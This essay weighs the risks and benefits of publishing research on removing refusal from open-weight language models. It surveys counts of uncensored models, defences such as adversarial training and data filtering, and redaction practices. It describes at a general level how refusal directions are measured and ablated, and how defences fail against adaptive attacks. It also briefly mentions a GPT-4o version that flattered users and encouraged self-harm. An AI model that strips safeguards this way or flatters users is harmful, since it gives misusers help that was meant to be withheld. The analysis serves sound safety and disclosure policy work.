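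Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a release by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state intelligence service might well find a carrier unaided, but we can't infer much from that about the much larger number of people with less skill and money. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from CTC at West Point on terrorist misuse of AI, accepts the view that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Most people with those preferences would get little from a paper on the geometry of refusal, but they could use a finished tool or an altered model.

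### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should give no weight to the common argument that a paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing.

Suppose ten teams discover the same way of suppressing refusal, and each would prefer that nobody published it. If each team publishes because it expects the others to, attackers get a technique that every team wanted to keep from them. Each team's prediction is correct only because the others reasoned the same way.

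The rule works less well when the other teams won't follow it. If a rival has announced that its paper on the same finding will appear next month, withholding the finding protects people for a month at most, though that may be long enough to warn a developer. Waiting can therefore still be useful, and a team that justifies publishing by saying others soon will should estimate how long the finding would otherwise stay private.

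Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This exclusion is harder to accept, because no decision made now can withdraw papers that attackers already have. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) tests whether a defence resists a known family of attacks, and justifies this by arguing that the attacks are public and simple to implement, and would still work if nobody published the evaluation. These are good reasons for testing a known attack, but they would not justify publishing a new one.

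The worry behind the exclusion is still sound, because a series of papers can turn a laboratory result into something anyone can use even though each paper adds only a little. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of GPT-2, whose text was hard to direct until later models such as Grover and CTRL began to make it easier. They therefore recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it. This is hard because authors can't foresee everything that others will build, but they can usually tell whether the obvious next step is an automated tool.

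### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help from a model, and 50 of them would get it without a new paper. Another 200 could not have made the finding themselves but could use the paper, and 10% of them succeed once it is published. The other 750 can't use the paper. Publication therefore raises the number of successes from 50 to 70.

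Now suppose that publication also leads to a fix, which stops 60% of successes on the copies of the model it reaches. If it reaches a share s of the copies, the number of successes is

70(1 − 0.6s).

This equals 50, the break-even point, at s ≈ 0.48, so the fix has to reach nearly half the copies before publishing does more good than harm.

| Share of copies the fix reaches | Successes with publication | Change from 50 |
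|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 more |
| 0.2 | about 62 | about 12 more |
| 0.48 | about 50 | none |
| 0.8 | about 36 | about 14 fewer |

The effectiveness of the fix matters as much as its reach. If the fix stopped less than about 29% of successful attacks, publication would do net harm even if every copy received it.

The example also assumes that misusers are spread evenly over fixed and unfixed copies. This may be roughly true of people who use a product somebody else runs, but it is unlikely for people who run their own copy, because they can choose one without the fix. If all of them did so, there would still be 70 successes with the fix on 80% of copies.

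The calculation also assumes that the fix exists only because of the publication. If the researchers could get the same fix by telling the developer privately, the number of successes would be 50(1 − 0.6s), which is lower than with publication for any s. At s = 0.8 it would be 26 instead of about 36. Private notice would lose this advantage if the developer ignored it, or if the fix needed ideas from people who would learn of the problem only through a paper.

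The calculation also treats all successes as equally harmful, leaves out those that happen before the fix arrives, and assumes that attackers don't find a way around the fix and that nobody turns the paper into a tool. If a tool allowed 600 people to use the finding instead of 200, with the same 10% success rate, there would be 110 successes before any fix. The fix would have to reach about 91% of copies for publication to break even.

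### Counting models without safeguards

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, but people have counted the altered models available for download. The most detailed count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

10a Labs searched the main platform for sharing open-weight models, using keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates. The language model GPT-5 sorted them into categories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original models, meaning ones whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed or weakened. Another 8,164 were repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were merged models and harmful training datasets.

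The researchers then searched a large code-sharing site for programs that used or recommended such models, and found 1,643. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. The whole set included general chatbots, security tools and document-processing programs.

Producers released an average of about 89 original models a month until October 2025. An automated removal tool appeared in November, and the average over the following four and a half months was about 338. 10a Labs had identified roughly 640 producers before the tool appeared and more than 1,055 by the end of that period. It identified about 29 new producers a month before the tool and about 92 a month after it.

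The tool probably didn't cause the whole increase. It accounted for 55.5% of new originals in November and 54% in early 2026. If its share was about 54% throughout, it produced about 183 models a month. Other methods would then have produced about 155, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, because many makers don't label their models with the method they used. But output may already have been rising before November, and an average over 22 months would hide that.

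The growth in applications, by contrast, began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the tool appeared. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs links the acceleration to a service that makes models easy to install and run. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mention that service, while only 14% mention downloading directly from the main platform. The difficulty of running altered models seems to have held application builders back more than a shortage of such models did.

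These figures have serious limits. GPT-5 classified each item once, no human checked a sample, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often the model was wrong. If it recognised every malicious application but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the true number would be about 274, or 17% of the total. It could also have missed some malicious applications, which would raise the true share. The study covers only two public platforms, and it probably undercounts applications in languages other than English because of a cap on search results.

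Even an accurate count would measure supply, not harm. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each (users star a project to bookmark it or show approval), so many may have hardly any users. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that developers can't see what people ask a model that runs on a private computer, and that the evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. One example is an extremist in a chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with such a model.

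### Papers and tools

The growth figures suggest that an easy tool does more than a paper to increase the number of people removing refusal. Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction in June 2024, about 17 months before the automated tool appeared. During those months, according to 10a Labs, removing refusal took working knowledge of a model's internals. Most people who might have wanted an altered model therefore couldn't have produced one, even though the method was public.

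People had also been removing refusal before that paper. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked 8,608 modified models on the same platform and dated the first acceleration to the summer of 2023, after popular open-weight models were released. Later jumps also tended to follow new releases. Attackers and hobbyists therefore had other ways of removing refusal, and would probably have used them on later models even if nobody had published the 2024 finding.

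However, Sokhansanj found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out. New base models also appeared in that period, so we can't tell from the timing whether they or the paper mattered more. According to WYSU, the platform listed about 600 models in 2024 that had been altered by the method that grew out of this research, and more than 6,000 by May 2026. People who used that method could have used another, but its popularity suggests they found it easier or better.

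The automated tool also depends on the earlier research and might not exist without the published method, even though its release looks like the decisive event in the monthly counts. This is a good reason to follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice and judge a line of research as a whole. The discovery that refusal could be traced to a direction probably helped attackers considerably over several years, while another paper on a carrier in a similar model, published after the tool, probably helps them very little.

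In a more controlled comparison from computer security, *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested whether AI agents could exploit software flaws with and without a proof of concept. Across two models and two groups of tasks, the agents succeeded 61 out of 102 times without one and 87 out of 102 times with one. They also used far less computation with one. These tasks don't involve refusal, but they show how much working code can help even an attacker that often succeeds without it.

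Artifacts from refusal research can save attackers work in the same way. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a method that strengthens refusal by changing a small part of a model. It warns that its most detailed files could help an attacker defeat refusal with "substantially less compute" than retraining. Readers don't need those files to learn that the method works.

Coding agents may be making papers more useful to attackers who can't write their own tools. The agents in *CyberDualEval* succeeded about 60% of the time with no code to start from, and *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* describes the known attacks on refusal as simple to implement. If an agent can turn a paper's method section into a working program, these attackers could use a new technique even if its code were withheld. But agents also make independent discovery easier, so withholding the technique itself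 would protect people for less time.

### Copies outlast takedowns

The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would go on working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

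Altered models are even harder to withdraw, because other people repackage them. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, and about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Most of the people who made copies did not remove safeguards themselves. When a platform deletes an original, copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and sometimes on other services.

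Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a platform could reduce the supply more by acting against them than against hundreds of small producers. One of the three, with 936 copies, has disappeared from the platform since 10a Labs collected its data. The researchers say its models survive as further copies elsewhere, but they don't report how many. Other people could also take over the work, since compressing a model is routine and has many legitimate uses.

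The timing of publication matters more because copies persist. Authors who discover that their code is helping attackers can take it down, but this won't affect the models people have already made with it.

### A widely copied model

If people have already altered a popular model, an attacker doesn't need research on refusal. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. In tests reported by CTC at West Point, two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests. People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay for one. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found such a service sold by subscription.

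Publishing a carrier's location in this kind of model adds little to what attackers already have. Most people who could use the paper could also download an altered copy, so they belong among the 50 in the invented example who would succeed anyway. Other findings about a popular model may help them more. CTC at West Point notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. A technique that avoided this damage would give attackers something new, even if the model already had thousands of altered copies.

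A model can also be widely available without being easy to alter. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* acknowledges that its method adds the most risk for models that existing refusal-removal tools don't handle. A working method for these models could enable attacks by many people who had been waiting for someone else to write one.

### A newly hardened model

Some developers try to build an open-weight model whose refusal is hard to remove. At first, no copies with refusal removed exist, and the standard tools may fail. A paper that explains how to defeat the protection could therefore help attackers far more than a paper about an older model.

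How much publication helps attackers depends partly on how soon skilled attackers would have succeeded anyway, and protections against them have a poor record. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews several, including one for which attack success returned to 0.65 after researchers rebuilt the attack for the protected model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* describes another that held against a very small attack but failed against a somewhat larger one. Casper and colleagues found that even methods designed to resist tampering usually failed after modest further training when independent teams tested them. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described the techniques for reducing risk in open-weight models as "immature".

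A skilled attacker can therefore guess that a new protection will fail, and learns little from a paper that only confirms it. The details of a successful attack are more useful, especially to people who would not have known how to adapt the older methods. Researchers can report that the protection failed, and how strong the attack was, without publishing those details.

Attackers also have less reason to attack a hardened model if an older model without safeguards can give the same harmful help, and most will use the older one. Anthropic's draft severity scale centres on capability gain for the same reason. The greatest concern is a hardened model much more capable than any model whose safeguards have been removed, because a successful attack would give people abilities they could not get elsewhere. CTC at West Point says that nobody outside the developers knows whether the newest and largest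 open-weight models resist the removal of their safeguards. The first public method that worked on one of them would be among the most dangerous findings in this field.

### An unreleased checkpoint

Without publication, attackers would be unlikely to have a finding about private checkpoints such as those of Lan and colleagues. But even with publication, few could misuse it, because only insiders and anyone who steals the file would have the checkpoint.

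The risk increases if the developer later releases the checkpoint or a model trained from it. Attackers could then use a description that was useless to them when it was published as a starting point. The same could happen if other developers later use the training method that caused the weakness for public models. Before publishing the details, researchers should find out whether the developer plans to release the weights and how widely others use the training method.

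## How much publication helps defenders

An attacker can sometimes use a finding about refusal on the day it appears. But defenders have to turn it into a better training method or test, apply that to a model, and get people to use the model. Since Arditi and colleagues tied refusal to a single direction in 2024, researchers have produced many methods and tests, but there is much less evidence that these have made released models harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open-weight models from four families with their predecessors, and the newer ones are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal.

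### Why refusal depends on so few directions

Labunets suggests that refusal is concentrated because developers teach models to refuse in nearly the same words. If almost every refusal in the training data begins "I'm sorry", each example pushes the model's activity the same way, and the pushes add up to one strong direction. Labunets measures how varied the openings are with a quantity called the stable rank, which here equals

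1 / (largest fₖ),

where fₖ is the share of refusals that begin with word k. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. The stable rank of the model's refusal activity was only about 1 to 3 on the datasets Labunets examined.

To test the explanation, Labunets trained copies of a small OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. Copies trained on more varied refusals had a smaller drop in refusal rate under an attack that removes a single direction. In the two copies that Labunets tracked during training, the largest drop was 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16, about a third smaller. If those rates come from the same 40 questions, the difference is seven answers. Both copies were most vulnerable during a short stretch of training and became less vulnerable afterward.

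Any developer could try varying the wording of some training data as a defence. However, Labunets studied one small model family in English and left out attacks that remove several directions. Labunets also thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

The same paper compares five publicly released OLMo 2 checkpoints. The earliest hardly refused anything, so there was little refusal to remove. The other four refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, but under attack one of them lost much less refusal than the other three. Labunets warns that the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one training stage, because the checkpoints differ in their training objectives, data and history.

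Naming the public checkpoints tells readers which ones are more exposed, and anyone can download them, unlike the checkpoints that Lan and colleagues kept private. The harm is probably slight, because the model has only about a billion parameters and anyone could repeat the measurement with 60 prompts. Developers can learn from the result that they should attack their own models at several stages of training. They could have learned this from a paper that didn't name the checkpoints, but nobody could have checked its result.

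### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

The best-known defence to come out of this research is refusal feature adversarial training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced it in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), a few months after the refusal direction became public. They had found that several quite different prompt attacks all work partly by weakening activity along that direction. Their method therefore removes the direction on a random share of harmful requests during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the method remeasures it every four steps.

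The table gives the success rate of an attack that removes the direction. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing anything.

| Model | No further training | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal feature adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The method also helped against attacks that only change the prompt. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 63.5% to 16.6%. The model's compliance with safe prompts fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, no more than under ordinary refusal training. R2D2, the defence that Lan and colleagues studied, reduced compliance to 80.0% and needed about 1,700 times as many forward passes (runs of the model) for each training step. Yu and colleagues themselves found that prompts that pushed the model into Italian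 or slang could still get harmful answers, possibly because the examples used to find the direction were too uniform.

A later test was much less favourable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six published defences on eight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and ran five kinds of attack against each. They scored every defended model as

(1 − harm) × (worst of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of general knowledge kept),

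so that a defence can't win by making the model refuse everything or talk nonsense. Refusal feature adversarial training scored below the undefended model on five of the eight. On one model with seven billion parameters, it lowered average harm under direction removal only from 0.801 to 0.734, and under an attack of a different type harm rose from 0.101 to 0.528.

This doesn't show that the original results were wrong. On a version of Mistral-7B, the closest match to the models in the first study, the defence still improved the score from 0.251 to 0.373. Brugere and colleagues also ran every defence at its published settings, and found that tuning could raise the scores of most defences by up to 0.32. But a developer who copied the method from the paper would also start from those settings, and might release a model that was less well protected than before.

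Brugere and colleagues also tested their own defence, which had the highest average score, 0.799. The next best defence scored 0.563, and the undefended models scored 0.469. Their defence trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction, which leaves an attacker little to measure. However, the prompts used in the attacks largely overlapped with those used to train the defence, and nobody tried an attack that ran a new search for a direction in the defended model. Given what happened to the earlier method, the result needs an independent test.

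Other defences have the same trouble with adaptive attacks. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a false signal for the attacker to remove, so that the real refusal mechanism stays in place. It doesn't require fine-tuning the original model, but a rebuilt attack succeeded against it 65% of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which also removes the direction at random during training, found that doing so too rarely gave weak protection and doing so too often caused excessive over-refusal. *Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will remove refusal, and its defence tries to corrupt the harmful answers that follow.

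### Preserving refusal during fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models for their own work, and some accidentally weaken the model's refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the model's refusal direction drifts during such training and that this drift is a main cause of the weakened refusal. It proposes a constraint that keeps the direction close to its original position. Across several datasets and models, the constraint reduced the safety loss while preserving the improvement on the fine-tuning task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to a small group of directions.

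Defenders can also repair a model after the damage. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) strengthened the original model's refusal direction in the weights of a chat model that had undergone medical fine-tuning. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Of two other measures of attack success, one fell from 18.4% to 10.8% and the other rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

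These methods protect against carelessness, but someone who wants to remove refusal will just leave out the constraint. The explanation is also in some doubt, because Lan and colleagues found that how far the directions moved did not predict how easily attacks succeeded. Drift may be harmful in only some kinds of training. Still, accidental damage is common enough to be worth preventing, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its customers has good reason to use such a method.

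### Testing a model with its refusal removed

Developers can also remove refusal from their own model to find out what it would do for someone determined to misuse it. The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus 1.5, an open model released in October 2026, made this part of their release process. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes how the institutions made a copy without refusal of every release candidate, tested the copies by hand for help with weapons, child sexual abuse and other harms, and gave outside evaluators access to them. A single risk could block the release if it was both likely and severe enough.

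Xu and colleagues reason that anyone can undo refusal in an open model, so passing a test only by refusing is little evidence that the model is safe to release. The smaller model gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of the direct harmful requests in HarmBench, but human-written jailbreaks succeeded 31.5% of the time. The team says its main defence against malicious use is the models' limited capability. It doesn't publish the manual tests' criteria, which could help an attacker, but will share a report of the review on request.

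This kind of defence weakens as models improve. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, the smaller model's score rose from 51.4% to 53.5% between versions, and the larger model's rose from 54.9% to 56.7%. Guessing would score about 25%. The increases are small, but testing models with refusal removed will matter more with each new version.

The method can miss some dangers. Removing refusal sometimes damages a model's other abilities, which makes the altered copy look less dangerous than a more careful attacker's version. An attacker can also train the model on new material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to assess what an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

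Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, used the same kind of test to compare ways of building safety into a model. They measured refusal in ten models with and without the direction, giving each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Six of the ten were versions of one small model whose developers had changed the data used in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. The changes included keeping only text rated safe, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful material, and adding examples of refusal. The version that combined all of these still refused most harmful prompts after the direction was removed. Versions with only one or two of the changes often lost much of their refusal.

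Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety is most fragile when it relies on refusal training alone. However, none of their six versions had refusal training alone, so that part of the conclusion depends on comparison with ordinary public models, which differ in many other ways. One of those public models lost no refusal, but an undefended model from the same family scored poorly when Brugere and colleagues attacked it, so the first study's attack may have been too weak. Agnihotri and colleagues also counted refusals without measuring whether the other answers would help a misuser, which the Apertus review tried to measure.

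### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusal is easy to remove, a developer can try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. Removing that knowledge after training has not worked well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse current "unlearning" methods. The alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material.

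In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

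The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless general text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the main alternatives to filtering.

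Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by combining filtering with active suppression of the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore a one-billion-parameter model's performance on medical text as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on viruses more in larger models. This is encouraging evidence against the worry that larger models will infer the missing facts, but it is not decisive because proteins are very different from ordinary text.

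O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from a prompt or search tool. None of the defences they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and retrieved documents.

Filtering also works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it is costly and prone to error on very large datasets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer can leave out much of virology and still sell a useful assistant, but few would leave out programming, even though Bengio and colleagues point out that it also helps with cyberattacks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a partial answer in which the developer trains the dual-use material back into a separate version. According to the paper, this should be fairly efficient for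 the developer but expensive for an attacker. Developers will still rely mainly on refusal to prevent misuse of abilities that everyone wants, so research on how refusal fails will remain useful.

### Which models a repair can reach

Publication helps defenders most with models that don't exist yet, but how soon they can use a finding depends on the defense. Developers have to filter training data before or during pretraining, so a finding published today comes too late to improve filtering for a model that has finished pretraining. They can still add varied refusals and adversarial training in the next update of an existing model.

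The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user at once. The developer can also limit how often people use it, watch for misuse and block accounts, all without knowing where refusal sits inside the model. Published research on refusal may still help, since companies with closed models frequently adopt techniques developed for open ones, according to Bengio and colleagues. Outsiders usually can't see whether that has happened, so the benefit could be larger than the public evidence suggests.

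Copies of a model that people have already downloaded are the hardest to repair. A company that discovers its fine-tuned model has become unsafe may gladly install a method that restores refusal without retraining. The makers of Apertus require people to accept a usage policy before downloading the model, which also gives the makers a way to send updates to those who deploy it. This helps honest users who would otherwise never hear of a problem, but misusers have no reason to install a fix.

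The defences therefore arrive late for the models in which researchers find the weaknesses. This delay is not a strong argument against publication, because the benefits mostly don't depend on the details that help attackers.

### Did defenders need the details?

The table separates the general fact that a weakness exists, a method for measuring it, and its exact location in a particular model.

| Benefit | What defenders needed | Need for a published location |
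|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data | The news that people can easily remove refusal | None |
| Varying the wording of refusals | The link between repeated wording and concentrated refusal | None |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | A method for measuring the direction | None, since training measures it repeatedly |
| Testing a model with refusal removed | A method for finding and removing the direction | None, since developers can measure their own model |
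| Restoring refusal after fine-tuning | The direction in the original model | Some, though anyone with the weights can measure it |
| Choosing between released checkpoints | Which checkpoint is more exposed | The checkpoint's name, but not the carrier's location |

Filtering, which has resisted tampering best so far, depended least on published research. Developers already had reasons to filter before the refusal direction was found, and the discovery mainly gave them another. Refusal feature adversarial training and the Apertus tests needed the method for finding the direction, which is also what attackers needed most. Keeping that method secret in 2024 would have slowed both sides, while publishing it without the direction's location in each model would have hardly hindered these defenders.

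A small company that has fine-tuned a well-known model and lacks the staff to measure the refusal direction could still save some work by using a published one. But publication would also save work for attackers with little skill, and the company could instead use a repaired model or a tool that measures the direction automatically.

Some specific findings are worth publishing because they help defenders, even though they may also help attackers. Brugere and colleagues name the defences that fail and the models on which they fail, and admit that this has some value to an attacker choosing a target. They published because people would otherwise keep relying on defences that don't work. A developer who read only that some defences sometimes fail would not know whether to replace its own. They withheld every defended and attacked checkpoint, which a developer doesn't need for that decision.

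## Whether defensive framing and redaction work

Most of the defences described so far did not depend on the details that help attackers most. Redaction, or leaving sensitive material out of a publication, could therefore protect people with little loss to defenders. It works only if authors notice a danger and withhold the material that creates it. Even then, somebody else may rebuild what they withheld.

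### What authors report

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, 37% mentioned possible misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Usable code was unavailable for 36% of the papers.

Researchers also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they proposed, while one team warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it. For research on refusal, the warning is closer to the truth, because attackers and defenders can use the same measurements.

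Some of the missing code is probably due to neglect rather than caution, because the 36% includes broken links and empty repositories.

The survey covers its own field well, including roughly a third of the security papers at the main conferences on language technology. But Lent and colleagues searched for three older kinds of attack, in papers from 2019 to 2024. Many of those papers studied models like BERT, which analyses text and does not refuse requests. The survey also left out preprints, where much of the work on refusal first appears. Its figures describe the habits of a research community that now publishes on refusal, but they don't measure how often papers on refusal discuss misuse.

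In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for security testing. They gathered the papers in June 2026, so their findings are much more current.

| What the paper contains | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment itself | 91% |
| Any ethics statement | 68% |
| Mention of possible misuse | 57% |
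| Both benefits and harms | 44% |
| A concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision to go ahead | 7% |

Nearly all the researchers took precautions to keep an agent from escaping their own laboratory. Only 15% took concrete steps to protect people whom someone else might attack with it, such as restricting access for security reasons or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share to 33%.

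Authors released their code or attack prompts for 19 of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse (61%) and 8 of the 23 that didn't (35%). The difference could be due to chance, and authors may write about misuse because they are releasing something dangerous. Either way, mentioning misuse is poor evidence that authors withheld anything. Authors cited security as a reason for withholding or restricting code in only four papers, and in another 23 they didn't say whether the code was available.

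These papers are also an imperfect guide to refusal research, because anyone who obtains an attack agent can use it against a stranger's network, whereas a study of refusal carriers usually needs further work to become a finished tool. But nine of the papers bear directly on refusal, since the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work. None of them reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a routine by-product.

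Both surveys record only what authors wrote down. A researcher may have emailed a company or deleted a dangerous file without mentioning it, so the true rates of disclosure and mitigation could be higher.

### What conferences require

Papers on refusal often go to conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Authors submit them through ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared peer-review system, and fill in a responsible research checklist that includes a question on whether they discussed potential risks. Under the guidance, they should consider dual use, and suggested remedies include gated release, where people must meet some condition before downloading a model. Answering no is not grounds for rejection if authors give a reason. Editors reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to give either a reason or the relevant section, and may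 also do so if the answers are wrong or misleading.

The checklist also covers the computing budget and the best training settings, which would help anyone trying to retrain a weak checkpoint. Authors could withhold these on safety grounds, but Lan and colleagues published both.

Since 2025, accepted papers have included their completed checklists as appendices, under a policy set out in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can now see how authors answered the questions about risk, which may encourage careful answers more than the threat of rejection does.

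Only about 4% of submissions have had a full ethics review in the past, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, and each of these reviews needs only one ethics reviewer. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tell reviewers that an ethics section is optional and that leaving it out does not justify a full review.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* sets the standard for a serious problem as an "increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. This test is weak for refusal research because methods for removing refusal are already common in the literature, so another one may fall within the norms however much harm they do together. It is also unclear how far ethics reviewers may consider the risks of publication. ACL recommends limiting ethics chairs to problems in how researchers carried out the work,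 but the same document lists failure to consider dual use as an ethical issue.

Reviewers can still ask for redaction in severe cases. ACL Rolling Review gives a sample review of a system that could expose people as gay or transgender, possibly wrongly. The reviewer concludes that the most the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code.

Security conferences have stricter written rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX also requires authors to analyse who could be affected and either describe mitigations or list the remaining risks. Only 37% of the 54 papers had a separate ethics section, though most predate the rules.

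Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any. The USENIX rule on remaining risks looks more useful than the others because it would require authors to compare the dangers they name with the material they withhold.

### Whether the redactions match the hazards

Lan and colleagues warn about weak checkpoints, attack-sensitive carriers and intervention strategies, but they mainly withhold attack material and trained models. Their paper still gives the attack success rate at each main checkpoint, the exact location of the best R2D2 carrier and the formulas for both interventions.

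On one reading, the redactions address a hazard that the warning doesn't mention. They remove attack strings and harmful answers, which are dangerous, but information about all three hazards the warning does name is still published.

On the other reading, withholding the trained models makes the rest nearly useless to outsiders. A carrier's location shows where in the network to look but doesn't give the direction itself. Finding the direction requires the weights, because it involves running the model on harmful and safe prompts and comparing its activity. Anyone who has the weights can also search for the location. The team's successful runs for measuring carriers, testing interventions and measuring over-refusal took less than four GPU-hours in total, so someone who stole a checkpoint would save very little by reading the location in the paper.

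An outsider could instead train a similar model, because the base model and settings are public. Repeating the R2D2 run would cost about $374 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate assumed in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research. But the new model would probably differ from the original. Its carriers and weak points might be in different places, so the outsider would still have to measure them.

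The second reading is more convincing for weak checkpoints and carriers, as long as the models stay private. It doesn't hold for the interventions, because their formulas are only a few lines long and a reader can apply them to any open-weight model after measuring its carriers. Withholding the formulas would still have achieved little, since they closely follow methods that were already public, and the interventions made the model refuse more at the late checkpoints.

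Other researchers might copy this release plan for a model that anyone can download, which would be riskier because every reader would have the weights. They might withhold the same prompts, strings and logs but publish the same kind of carrier location. That location would still save a skilled attacker only a few hours. It would be more useful to someone who could run an intervention but not search for a carrier. For a public model, researchers could report that the carrier moved and share its exact positions only with people who want to check the claim.

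### What readers can still check

Readers will be able to check some of the claims that Lan and colleagues make more fully than others.

| Claim | What the planned release allows | What a fuller test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks understate the weakness of late checkpoints | Comparing the published rates | The model's answers, to check the judge |
| The best carrier moved during training | Inspecting the selection code, and repeating the selection if the tables include every candidate's score | The checkpoints |
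| Refusal stayed close to one-dimensional | Inspecting the formula and how the code applies it | The checkpoints, to measure the directions again |
| The interventions change refusal | Comparing rates before and after | The checkpoints |
| Another training run would show the same pattern | Nothing | Retraining with different random seeds |

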